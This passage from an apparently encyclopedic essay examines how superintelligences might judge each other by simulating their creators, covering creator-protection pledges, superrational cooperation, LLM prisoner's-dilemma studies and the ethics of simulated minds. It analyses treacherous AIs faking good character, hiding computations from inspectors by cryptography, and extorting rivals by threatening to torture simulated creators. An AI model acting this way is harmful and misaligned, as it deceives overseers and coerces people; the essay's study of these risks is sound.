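Christiano also gave a reason to cooperate that appeals to people who consider only what their choices cause. A civilization deciding whether to hand over its world can't tell whether it is real or a simulation being tested. If it is being tested, agreeing could win it a real world. Whether this works depends on how accurately the simulators can judge its intentions, since it might pretend to be generous and then keep everything. Christiano called the plan "completely insane" and preferred that humans build an AI that shares their values.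 He suggested a good successor as a backup if that proves too difficult.

### Rewarding an agent for how it treated its creators

B could follow a rule that rewards or punishes agents for how they treated their creators, instead of predicting what A will do. The forum post *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence) proposes that humanity broadcast a pledge to follow such a rule. The pledge is that if humans build a faithful successor, it will cooperate with faithful successors whose creators also made the pledge. It will defect against any superintelligence that doesn't share its own creators' values, and against faithful successors whose creators knew about the pledge but didn't make it.

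The pledge is meant to change what an unfaithful AI does long before it meets anyone. If the AI expects to meet agents that have made the pledge, it may rewrite itself to serve its creators better and so avoid a war. The post assumes that each AI expands at the same speed in every direction, so its resources grow with the cube of its age, and that its chance of winning a war is proportional to its resources. An AI twice as old as its rival would then win eight times out of nine. The younger AI might gladly give up part of what it has to avoid the war.

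The post proposes punishing creators who don't join the pledge, because they would benefit from it without helping to enforce it. The post acknowledges that today's radio signals would remain legible for only a few hundred light-years, so most creators would never hear of the pledge. The agents are supposed to verify the pledge by inspecting each other's source code, which may be impossible. But B could look for evidence in A's origin data, such as whether the humans made a public pledge and tried to build it into their AI.

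The 2025 proposal to warn aliens about AI from Earth is milder than the pledge, since it would reward any AI that has treated its creators well. Humans would also promise to do the same for any AI the aliens build. The two rules can give opposite results for an AI that doesn't share its creators' values but leaves them a planet and lets them live well. Under the pledge, that AI would face war unless it had changed its values, while the 2025 proposal would reward it.

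Either rule can work even if aliens don't exist, as long as the AI thinks they might. A defender of the 2025 proposal compared it to shouting out of an open window that there is a killer in the room, when the killer can't be sure whether police are outside. A critic replied that the broadcast then adds nothing, because the AI can worry about aliens whether or not anyone sends a message.

A forum post on why an AI might preserve its creators argued that living creators would be better evidence of good character than a mind open to inspection, because outsiders could see them, at least in principle, without the AI having to expose its code. This evidence is strong only if treacherous agents rarely produce it. Suppose 90 percent of trustworthy agents keep their creators alive, but so do 60 percent of treacherous ones, because leaving one planet alone is a small sacrifice for a good reputation.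 If B began with even odds that A was trustworthy, seeing living creators would raise its confidence to only 60 percent. If just 10 percent of treacherous agents kept their creators alive, its confidence would rise to 90 percent. The post also acknowledged having no strong answer to a worry raised by a friend of the writer, that an AI might force its creators to smile for the cameras.

Somebody also has to carry out the punishments. In Slate Star Codex's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a newly created AI simulates the oldest superintelligence it can imagine to negotiate its own surrender. The simulated elder replies that when it was new, it couldn't know whether it was the oldest either. They agree that the stronger of any two superintelligences will protect the weaker one's values. The elder also threatens to destroy any AI that hasn't promised to spare the species that would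 have created the elder, even in a world where the elder never existed.

One commenter on the story doubted that an AI would risk its life to carry out that threat. An AI that had conquered many young civilizations might be far stronger than the one trying to punish it, and the war would mostly benefit competitors that didn't exist yet. Another observed that the bargain suits only agents that value each additional gain less than the last. A paperclip maximizer that values every paperclip equally would rather have a 50.001 percent chance of the whole universe than a guarantee of half.

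The creators may also have been careful but unlucky. A commenter on the story imagined an AI whose creators had botched its goals so badly that hardly any other species would have made the same mistake. That AI might best achieve its goals by destroying itself and a large part of the nearby galaxies, so threatening to destroy it wouldn't deter it. Even if its creators had been careful, the AI would get the same treatment under the pledge as one built by people who never tried to make it safe.

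Such a rule could also make B refuse good partners. Suppose an unfaithful A has an 80 percent chance of matching B's choice, because it makes decisions in a way that leads it to cooperate. B could expect 2.4 points from cooperating but only 2 from keeping the pledge. Keeping it makes sense only if the threat changes enough other agents' behavior to make up the difference, which B might never find out.

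*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) suggests that established superintelligences would probably care more about whether a newcomer is cooperative than about the direction of its goals. A newcomer may be more cooperative if modest resources satisfy it. Bostrom thinks humans would much prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1 percent chance of 100. If failed attempts to give an AI its creators' values tend to produce AIs that want unlimited resources, neighboring agents have a reason to prefer AIs that share their creators' values.

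But Bostrom also considers a case in which most established superintelligences came from such failures. If the failures usually lead to the same goal, these superintelligences might welcome another AI that shares it, even one with an unlimited appetite. They would then have no reason to adopt the pledge, and might instead distrust a faithful successor.

### Cooperation by similar reasoning

A and B might cooperate even if neither has kind creators, as long as they think alike. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* discusses a game devised by Douglas Hofstadter, in which an organizer writes to twenty people and asks each to reply with C or D without talking to the others. Sending C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while sending D gives the sender $5. The organizer tells the players that they were chosen because they reason in similar ways about strange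 problems.

Each player gets $5 if everyone sends D and $38 if everyone sends C. But a player gets $5 more by sending D, whatever the others do. Hofstadter thought the players should send C anyway, because people who reason alike will probably reach the same answer. He called this superrationality. The argument is most persuasive if all 20 players are exact copies of one another in identical rooms, since it is hard to see how they could choose differently.

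With many players, the similarity doesn't have to be close. Suppose one player's choice of C raises each other player's probability of sending C by d. That player gives up $5 and can expect to gain 19 × $2 × d, or $38d, so sending C is worthwhile if d is more than about 13 percentage points. In Yudkowsky's game, where B has only one partner, B's cooperation has to make A's at least 67 percentage points more likely.

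Not everyone accepts this reasoning, because the letters don't influence each other and, in causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice will cause. In evidential decision theory, the agent also considers what its choice reveals about others who think as it does. The threshold for r in origin verification relies on the same disputed step if A predicts B by studying B's creators. B's choice can't change those creators, so if B follows causal decision theory, it will defect however high r is. It has a causal reason to cooperate only if A will observe its choice or if B might be inside A's simulation.

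Learning too much about a partner can also weaken the case for cooperating. Oesterheld points out that people usually have other evidence about what someone will do, so their own choice adds little evidence. Suppose B learned for certain from a simulation that A would cooperate whatever B did. B's choice would no longer be evidence about A's, and B would do better to defect. B needs to learn what kind of agent A is and how A would respond to each of B's choices.

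A birth simulation could help B judge how similar A's reasoning is to its own. B might find that A's creators worked out for themselves why agents that think alike should cooperate, and taught A this reasoning. B would then need to know only whether A still reasoned that way, not whether A was kind.

### How AI models treat partners they know something about

Researchers have begun to test whether language models cooperate more when they know something about their partner. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They gave each model a score from 0 to 100 percent for how similar its partner was to it, and recorded ten decisions at each score. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, defected almost every time.

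Six of the models always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent. They began cooperating consistently at scores somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent similarity, in seven decisions out of ten, and never cooperated above that. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every score.

Some models treated the score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice as they did. They usually assumed that a partner who didn't match would defect, as in the calculation of r. A few assumed that such a partner would do the opposite of what they did. With Yudkowsky's payoffs, that assumption raises the threshold from 2/3 to 5/6, because defecting could then earn 5.

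The models' written reasoning suggests that most of them cooperated out of self-interest rather than kindness. They almost always considered their own payoff and rarely mentioned the total for both players. At high similarity, up to 96 percent of the reasoning included some form of superrational argument. In Kundu and colleagues' formal model of this behavior, an agent considering a new strategy expects its partner to switch too with probability b. With Yudkowsky's payoffs, an agent that switches from cooperating to defecting can expect 2b + 5(1 − b) points. If b is at least 2/3, this is no better than the 3 points it already gets.

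However, the models' choices depended little on what the scores meant. Scores had similar effects whether they came from comparing answers about science, moral dilemmas or personality. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to random scores, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models read each other's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they consistently rated it as high and cooperated more reliably. GPT-5.4 mini defects even when told that the two models are exactly alike, so a partner like it could easily cheat such models.

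Kundu and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which cooperation depended on whether models expected to reach the same conclusion rather than whether they were the same model. This suggests that B could learn more from how A reasons than from who built A. They also cite Anthropic's finding, from its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tend to view evidential decision theory more favorably. If that continues, superintelligences may be more open to cooperating with agents that think like them.

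Telling a model that it is playing against itself has less predictable effects. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a 20-round game in which two players each receive 10 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so a player gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes. The researchers told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves.

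In one version of the game, Long and Teplica instructed GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to put the common good first. GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less per round when told its partner was another GPT-4o. In another version, they instructed Sonnet 4 to maximize its own score and GPT-4o to put the common good first. Sonnet 4 contributed 3.9 points more when told it was playing itself. When they reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the partner's name every round and no longer asked for reasoning, most of the differences shrank to less than one point. Sonnet 4's outputs had occasionally included complaints about the repeated reminders, so the way the game was presented may have caused some of the original effect.

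Expecting to meet the same partner again also affected models differently from people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared games with a fixed partner to games with changing partners. Humans cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent with changing ones. The model Phi cooperated less with a fixed partner (28 percent) than with changing ones (50 percent), while Gemma cooperated only slightly more with a fixed partner (93 percent versus 88). Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions, so a partner that knew this could have defected every time without losing Qwen's cooperation.

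## The moral status and treatment of simulated creators

Before deciding whether to cooperate, B may simulate more years of human life than have ever been lived. Using the figures Bostrom used, a thousand 30-year runs with ten billion people each would contain about 60 times as many years of life as all of human history. At today's death rates, more than two billion people would die in each run.

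These deaths matter if simulated people are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter morally for their own sake. In *Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines an intelligence agency that builds simulated humans with complete simulated brains and tortures them to learn how people react. This is horrific if they are conscious and suffer, but it may be acceptable if they feel nothing.

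### Would simulated people feel anything?

Bostrom's simulation argument assumes substrate-independence, the idea that a mind depends on how a system processes information, not on what it is made of. Bostrom only needs to assume that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced a brain's processing in fine detail, for example neuron by neuron, not that every program that behaves like a person is conscious. *Sims and Vulnerability* quotes a related argument: brain cells obey the laws of physics, mathematics can describe them as precisely as anyone likes, and a computer can solve the equations. This supports the view that a computer could reproduce everything a brain does, but people who accept that still disagree about whether the computer would feel anything.

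Chalmers defended the idea that experience doesn't require living tissue with a thought experiment in the 1990s. Surgeons replace a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The patient behaves the same throughout and keeps saying that nothing has changed. If experience required living tissue, it would have to fade or vanish along the way without the patient noticing, which Chalmers found very implausible.

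The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program imitating the brain need not be conscious, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. He thought consciousness comes from the brain's biology. Other theories tie consciousness to physical structure without requiring living cells. According to integrated information theory, it depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. An ordinary computer has the same circuits even when it simulates a brain, so on this theory it would have little or no consciousness. According to electromagnetic field theories, consciousness belongs to the field produced by the brain's activity, and a simulation only calculates that field.

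If one of the physical theories is right, B could avoid harming anyone by running its simulations on ordinary hardware. It would learn just as much, because the simulated people would make the same choices whether or not they felt anything. But these theories are disputed, and if they are wrong, B could harm ten trillion people.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, think that the biological and physical views have weak support, and they cite two surveys. Among philosophers of mind surveyed in 2020, 50 percent accepted or leaned toward the view that future AI systems could be conscious, and 22 percent rejected it or leaned against it. In a survey of consciousness scientists, 67 percent thought machines could be conscious and 12 percent thought they couldn't. Most of the experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) also considered conscious computer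 systems possible in principle, and brain emulation was one of the routes they suggested.

B has a reason for caution even if it can't settle the question. Bradley and Saad argue that, on current evidence, it would be unreasonable to put the chance that a brain emulation has interests comparable to a human's below 1 percent. They think that even at 1 percent, treating one badly needs a justification, since nobody would accept that level of risk from an airline. For B's ten trillion people, a 1 percent chance means an expected 100 billion moral patients, about as many as all the humans who have ever lived. That expected number is a little misleading, because the people in B's simulations are probably either all conscious or all unconscious. It may not persuade someone who distrusts calculations with small probabilities and huge stakes. Bradley and Saad reply that imposing such a risk needs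 defending even if ethics involves more than expected value.

### Between a person and a statistic

The answer may also depend on how much detail B includes. Suppose B wants to know whether the director of A's laboratory would have delayed a launch to repeat a safety test. B could emulate the director's whole brain and watch the decision. It could instead write a smaller program that calculates a choice from only what the director knew, wanted and feared. Or it could study 10,000 similar decisions and find that 70 percent of directors delayed.

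The emulation has the strongest claim to be a moral patient. The forecast has almost no claim, because nothing in a table of percentages thinks or feels as the director did. The program that models only decisions is much harder to classify.

In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky doubted that simplifying a model of a person would ensure that it isn't conscious. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, which required calculating where a simplified Uranus would be from moment to moment. The most accurate model of a person may likewise be one that thinks much as the person does. If asked whether it is conscious, it would answer yes for much the same reasons as the person would. Yudkowsky said it would be convenient if a model full of abstractions couldn't be conscious, but that nobody knew this to be true. The abstract parts still interact, and the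 whole system might still feel something.

Arbital's *Mindcrime* adds that a model can be a person without being the same person as its subject. If B gets the director's character completely wrong, it may have created a different person, whose suffering would count just as much. A simulation that is too inaccurate to reveal anything about A can therefore still contain many moral patients.

Capacities other than feeling may also matter morally. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI system without feelings could in principle be a person in the political philosopher John Rawls's sense, which requires the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of what is good in life. The paper does not claim that today's systems have these capacities. But a birth simulation is supposed to reveal how the creators thought about fairness toward strangers and what they wanted their AI to achieve,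 so a model of them reduced to what B needs could lose the capacity for pain and still keep both of the capacities Rawls described.

Moral status may also come in degrees, as one of Yudkowsky's commenters suggested by comparing humans, dogs and flies. If so, a rough model of a shopkeeper might matter a little, and ten billion such models in every run could together matter a lot.

### Mind crime and a test for persons

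Bostrom suggested the term "mind crime" for harm of this kind. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) apply it to computations that are morally wrong regardless of their effects on the outside world, for example because they contain mistreated conscious minds. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI creates trillions of conscious simulated people to learn about human psychology. It exposes them to various situations, studies their reactions, and destroys them when it has learned enough, much as scientists do with laboratory rats. He thought this could be as bad as genocide, though he didn't think creating conscious simulations was necessarily wrong.

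A birth simulation comes very close to that example. Most writers on mind crime worry that an AI might commit it by accident. Arbital points out that an AI might model a person in too much detail while working out what the writer of a toaster's instructions meant, or how life on other planets could have developed. Origin verification, however, works by simulating another civilization's people deliberately.

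Yudkowsky proposed a safeguard called a nonperson predicate, a test that an AI would apply to a computation before running it. The test returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a program that is a person. An AI could have several such tests and run anything that at least one of them cleared. Because the test can return "don't know", its designers don't need a full theory of consciousness, only enough understanding to recognize some computations that certainly lack it. For the same reason, Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a test.

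Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Nonperson predicate* that a test that clears only rocks as nonpersons would be perfectly safe but useless. A useful test has to clear programs complex enough to predict people. In 2008, he admitted that he didn't have such a test.

A model can contain a person without looking like one. An AI can't give blanket approval to simulations of gravity, for example, because a large enough system of orbiting bodies could be arranged to work as a computer, and that computer could run a mind. An AI that wants accurate predictions will also tend to exploit any gap in its test for models that contain people. If the test blocks direct models of humans, the most accurate model that remains may be a person whom the test fails to recognize. The test itself also has to be safe. If it runs a program to find out whether the program is conscious, any harm will have begun before the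 test gives a result. A commenter on Arbital added that even a test that only analyzes the program might create a mind during its analysis.

Yudkowsky objected to leaving the problem to a superintelligence because an AI might have to simulate people to learn what people would regard as a person, and so commit the crime while trying to define it. Paul Christiano disagreed. He argued that an AI with only a rough understanding of human values could tell that its makers would dislike being simulated in full without being asked, and that it could avoid the doubtful cases or ask about them. Yudkowsky thought that a rough understanding wouldn't be enough to judge which programs were conscious.

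Christiano's reply seems like good advice for an AI doing ordinary work, because most useful computations are nowhere near the borderline of moral status. It helps B less, because a detailed simulation of A's creators is about as clear a case of moral status as a computation can be, and it would fail any sound test. At best, B could use a test to identify which of its simplified models are morally safe to run.

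### What B would owe them

Bradley and Saad examine what people might owe a simulated mind through the story of Emma, a brain emulation that a company called OpenMind builds in 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers. To make sure that Emma is safe, the company deceives her about where she is, induces fear when she has unwanted thoughts, erases her memories and deletes many copies of her. Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs that it commits. Several would apply to simulated creators too, including wrongful creation, suffering, deception, surveillance, confinement and destruction. Others would apply less, because B wants to see how the creators really think and has no reason to brainwash them. (An exception is Bostrom's suggestion that simulators edit the memories of people who notice something odd.)

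Suffering is the hardest of these to avoid, because it belongs to the history that B is trying to reproduce. If the real director lost a child, the simulated one has to lose a child too. B can't change the original bereavement, but it causes new grief in the simulated director. Bostrom questioned whether a ban on simulating our ancestors would make sense when people generally think it good that humanity exists. Parents, like B, create people who will suffer, but parents can't abolish illness. B could cure every disease in the simulation and chooses not to because it would spoil the results.

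B might answer that most of the simulated people have lives worth living. Bradley and Saad don't think this settles the matter. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who observes that having helped a colleague get a raise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. One person's pleasant life also doesn't compensate anyone else for suffering, and in 1,000 histories of a whole planet, some people will live in almost constant misery.

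The procedure by design deceives the creators and doesn't get their consent, because B keeps them ignorant of the test so that they won't act differently to impress it. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* suggests that simulated tests could be more ethical than real ones, partly because participants might be able to consent. B can't get their consent without telling them about the test, and nobody can consent to being created.

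B could look for consent from the people it would simulate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that governments consider banning simulations of living people who haven't agreed to them. Suppose A's creators had included a signed statement in the origin data permitting any agent to simulate them. A simulation that starts 30 years earlier would contain their younger selves, who had never signed anything, and billions of other people who were never asked. The statement would also show that the creators expected an audience, which makes their good behavior less convincing.

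Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that AIs able to judge their own existence should be likely to approve of having been created. B could apply this standard to simulated people by revealing the truth at the end of a run and asking them. Their answer would come too late to change what happened in the run, but could affect how B treated them afterward and whether it did more runs. Bostrom and Shulman also warn against relying on engineered approval, so B couldn't just adjust the simulated people until they said yes.

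Once B has its answer, it has no further use for the simulated people. The original LessWrong proposal ruled out destroying them at that point. If they are persons, switching off one run kills ten billion of them. They wouldn't feel anything, but most people think that killing someone painlessly in their sleep still harms that person. The victims lose the rest of their lives, and B can't argue that they had nothing to lose, since it could let those lives go on.

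By contrast, *Law without law* (2017) develops a physical theory in which what an observer will experience next depends on probabilities that hold whether or not anyone simulates that observer. In this theory, running a closed simulation, one that nobody interferes with from outside, only displays a world. Simulating torture would therefore be no worse than watching a documentary about a war, and stopping the simulation would be no worse than turning the documentary off. If this is right, B owes the people in such a simulation nothing. B would still have to be careful, because steering a run toward known events or editing someone's memory would mean that the simulation was no longer closed. The theory is far from established, and being wrong about it would be disastrous for the people simulated.

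There is also disagreement about how to count repeated lives. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. *Replication Ethics* (2017) examines whether running one good life N times is as valuable as creating N people, using the case of emulated people in a sealed computer that nobody observes. B's runs would mostly differ from one another, since B fills the gaps in the record differently each time, so it could rarely dismiss a life as a repeat. The exception is any period that several runs share. Sharing the first 25 of 30 years among 1,000 runs cuts total experience to about a sixth, but there are still ten trillion people when the runs end.

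### Whether peace could justify it

B's best defense is that the alternative would be worse. Two superintelligences that don't trust each other might fight a war that kills far more people than the simulations harm, or miss an opportunity to save lives.

The stakes would have to be very high to justify running the simulations. If simulated people count as much as real ones, shutting down a single full simulation would kill ten billion people for a chance to save the one billion extra lives that cooperation saves in Yudkowsky's story of the fatal disease. Preventing a war across many inhabited galaxies could easily outweigh those deaths, but B would need some reason to think that such a war was likely and that the simulations would help prevent it.

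Bradley and Saad are skeptical of such defenses. They point out that people have often justified atrocities against outsiders by the benefits to their own group. They also discuss a company that mistreats its emulations because it fears that a less ethical rival will otherwise get ahead. If every company reasons this way, they create the race they feared. Similarly, if A and B each simulate the other's creators only because they expect the other to demand that much evidence, they could avoid the simulations by agreeing to accept less evidence.

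The defense also justifies only as many runs as B needs to decide. Suppose B would cooperate if it thought at least 67 percent of possible histories led to a trustworthy agent, and 90 of the first 100 runs produce one. The standard error is three percentage points, so the result is already far above the threshold. The next 900 runs would reduce the error to one point, but they would require simulating nine trillion more people and would almost certainly not change B's decision. B should check the results after each batch and stop as soon as it knows enough to decide.

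Some agents may refuse to run any simulations. Turchin and colleagues describe the view that simulating the past would always be a mind crime, and note that if kind superintelligences refuse to simulate history, indifferent ones run most of the simulations. Similarly, the agents most likely to make good partners might be the least willing to verify origins by simulation, so B shouldn't treat a refusal as a sign of bad faith.

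### Gentler ways to run the simulations

A coarser model saves computing power and may also reduce the number of moral patients. If B simulates only 100,000 people in detail, 1,000 runs contain 100 million such people instead of ten trillion. This reduces the number of moral patients only if the simplified people around them aren't persons, which a nonperson predicate would have to establish.

Bostrom and Shulman mention that digital actors, like human ones, could play characters who suffer, if the actors themselves were well off. B could employ minds that study the creators' writings and then play the creators, knowing that they are performing. The actors could consent, and nobody would have to die when the performance ended. But an actor who imagines a grieving parent vividly enough might create a second mind that really grieves, which Bostrom and Shulman would not allow. An actor who avoids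 this by imagining the parent less vividly may be less accurate about the moments that B cares about most.

B could try to leave out the worst experiences. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a benevolent simulator might turn off people's experience during periods of intense pain. That is easy only if experience is separate from the processing that controls behavior. If that processing is what makes someone conscious, B can't calculate exactly how a burn victim reacts without producing the pain. It could skip the hours after the accident and insert a memory of them, but it would need to know what the memory should contain, and remembering might hurt too. Removing the ability to feel pain would change people's behavior from childhood on. Perhaps the least bad option is to cut only episodes that have little to do with the creators, such as a famine on another continent, and accept that the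 simulation will be slightly wrong.

B can stop a simulation without erasing it. Arbital's list of precautions includes storing simulated people instead of discarding them, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of early AIs so that they can benefit later. A person whom B paused and restarted after a million years wouldn't notice the gap. In theory, storage needn't take much space. If a complete record of one brain takes 10^16 bits, B needs 10^29 bits for ten trillion people, and Seth Lloyd's theoretical one-kilogram computer, which Bostrom cites, could hold about 10^31 bits. But storage only postpones the decision about whether to erase them. Bradley and Saad raised this problem about backups of Emma, asking what would keep someone from eventually destroying them.

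The fullest remedy is to let the simulated people go on living. Running all ten trillion at normal speed would use about a ten-trillionth of the computing power of the planet-sized computer in Bostrom's estimates. Bostrom and colleagues argue that when resources are this plentiful, it hardly matters how much an agent cares about a moral goal that needs few resources, as long as it cares at all. If B gave the simulated people even a tiny weight, it would keep them running. A paperclip maximizer would give them no weight, so it would keep them running only if A made that a condition of cooperating.

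The people would still need a future that B could accept. Each run ends when they have built a superintelligence, and B can't safely leave 1,000 superintelligences running unsupervised. B could remove the superintelligence from each simulated world, but it would then have to tell the inhabitants why or deceive them again. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes minimal standards for sentient digital minds, including a way to express a wish to leave their circumstances. B could meet that standard by letting people choose between staying, pausing and moving to a better simulation. If A turned out to be a faithful successor and the two agents made peace, B could also send the people to A, which might welcome them.

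### Why neither agent can be sure of the other

A faithful successor to humanity would worry as much about a war orphan in B's simulation as about one on Earth. If B was faithful to its own creators, it would likewise worry as much about them inside a simulation as outside one.

Even if A means well, it might hurt the creators it simulates, because their biology is different and it may not know what harms them. Bostrom and colleagues note that treatment that would be wrong for a biological creature may be harmless to some digital minds, and Bradley and Saad raise the opposite possibility of "alien harms" that no human could experience or imagine. For example, B's creators might suffer terribly if they can't sense their home planet's magnetic field, and A might leave the field out to save computing power. A could avoid such mistakes by asking B what its creators need. B would have a reason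 to answer honestly, since it wants them to be well, but the answer could also reveal how to hurt them.

How an agent treats helpless people when nobody is watching would be excellent evidence of its character, perhaps better than anything in the birth simulation, but other agents don't see it. Bostrom and colleagues observe that digital minds can suffer inside a processor without a voice or a face to show it. B could open one simulation to A and let A talk to its contented inhabitants, but that would not show that B had no second simulation in which it mistreated them.

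To prove that, B would have to account for almost everything its computers did. A planet-sized computer can simulate one person for 30 years in about 10^-17 seconds. Even if A could verify the purpose of 99.999 percent of the machine's operations in a year, the rest would be enough to repeat all 1,000 full runs about three million times.

Bostrom and Shulman describe an inspector that might help, a digital mind with full access to a private computer. It would report only whether it found a crime, then forget everything else it saw. Anyone could read the inspector's source code to check how it worked. The inspector would let B keep its secrets, but it could examine only the computers it knew about. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that B might also use cryptography to hide what it was doing. Some methods allow a computer to work on encrypted data without decrypting it, so an inspector could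 see that a computation was running but not that it contained people. The inspector would also need a reliable way to recognize a mistreated mind.

Even if all of that worked, it would be unclear why the agents needed to verify origins. If A can place a trusted inspector over every computer B has, the inspector can read B's code and confirm that no other program is in control. A would then have everything it needed for ordinary code inspection except a way to understand the code.

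The order of events is another difficulty. Before A sends its origin data, it would like an assurance that B will treat the simulated people well, but that is when it has the least reason to trust B. By the time the simulations have given both sides some grounds for trust, the simulated people have already lived through whatever B did to them.

### Simulated creators as hostages

B could use accurate origin data not only to study A's creators but also to make as many copies of them as it liked, threaten to torture them, and demand half of A's galaxy. A could not rescue the copies or take back the data. Bostrom and Shulman remark that when software can be a person, pirating it can amount to kidnapping.

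A bluff would be nearly as useful to B as a real threat, because A can't see whether B is simulating the people, and any recording B sends could be fake. If A gives in whenever a threat is credible, B can collect the ransom without simulating anybody. But demanding proof encourages B to create real victims.

A could adopt a policy of never paying. An agent that only wants resources has no reason to threaten someone who won't give in, so the policy would protect the simulated people from such an agent if B believed it. But B can watch the birth simulation to see how A's creators responded to kidnappers and blackmail. If they usually paid to save their families, B may guess that A would too. A might have since rewritten itself to resist extortion, but B would see only the creators. Refusing to pay also wouldn't protect the simulated people from an agent that enjoys cruelty.

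Each side would hold hostages, so fear of retaliation might keep them both honest. That works up to a point between two faithful successors, although neither could observe whether the other was keeping its side. It fails completely if B is a paperclip maximizer, because B can hand over a perfect record of its creators without losing anything it cares about. A gives B something to threaten and gets nothing similar in return. So a procedure meant to identify agents that share their creators' values also gives an advantage to agents that don't.

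Refusing to send any data would reduce the danger but not remove it. B may have picked up enough old broadcasts from Earth to invent plausible humans, and an A that cares about humans in general would care about those too. Detailed records from A would let B simulate particular people, which would give B a much stronger hold over A if A feels a special duty to the individuals who built it or to the families it promised to protect.

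A could send its data in stages. Public writings and economic statistics might be enough for a forecast or a rough model of how its creators made decisions. A could hold back genomes, brain recordings and private letters until B had kept some smaller agreements. Until then, B's conclusions about A would be less reliable, perhaps too unreliable for B to accept if the stakes were high. The agents could instead build a simulator together, in a place both could watch, and have it destroy the data or return the simulated people to their own side afterwards. That would protect the simulated people only inside that machine, so each agent would also have to make sure that the other didn't leave with a copy.
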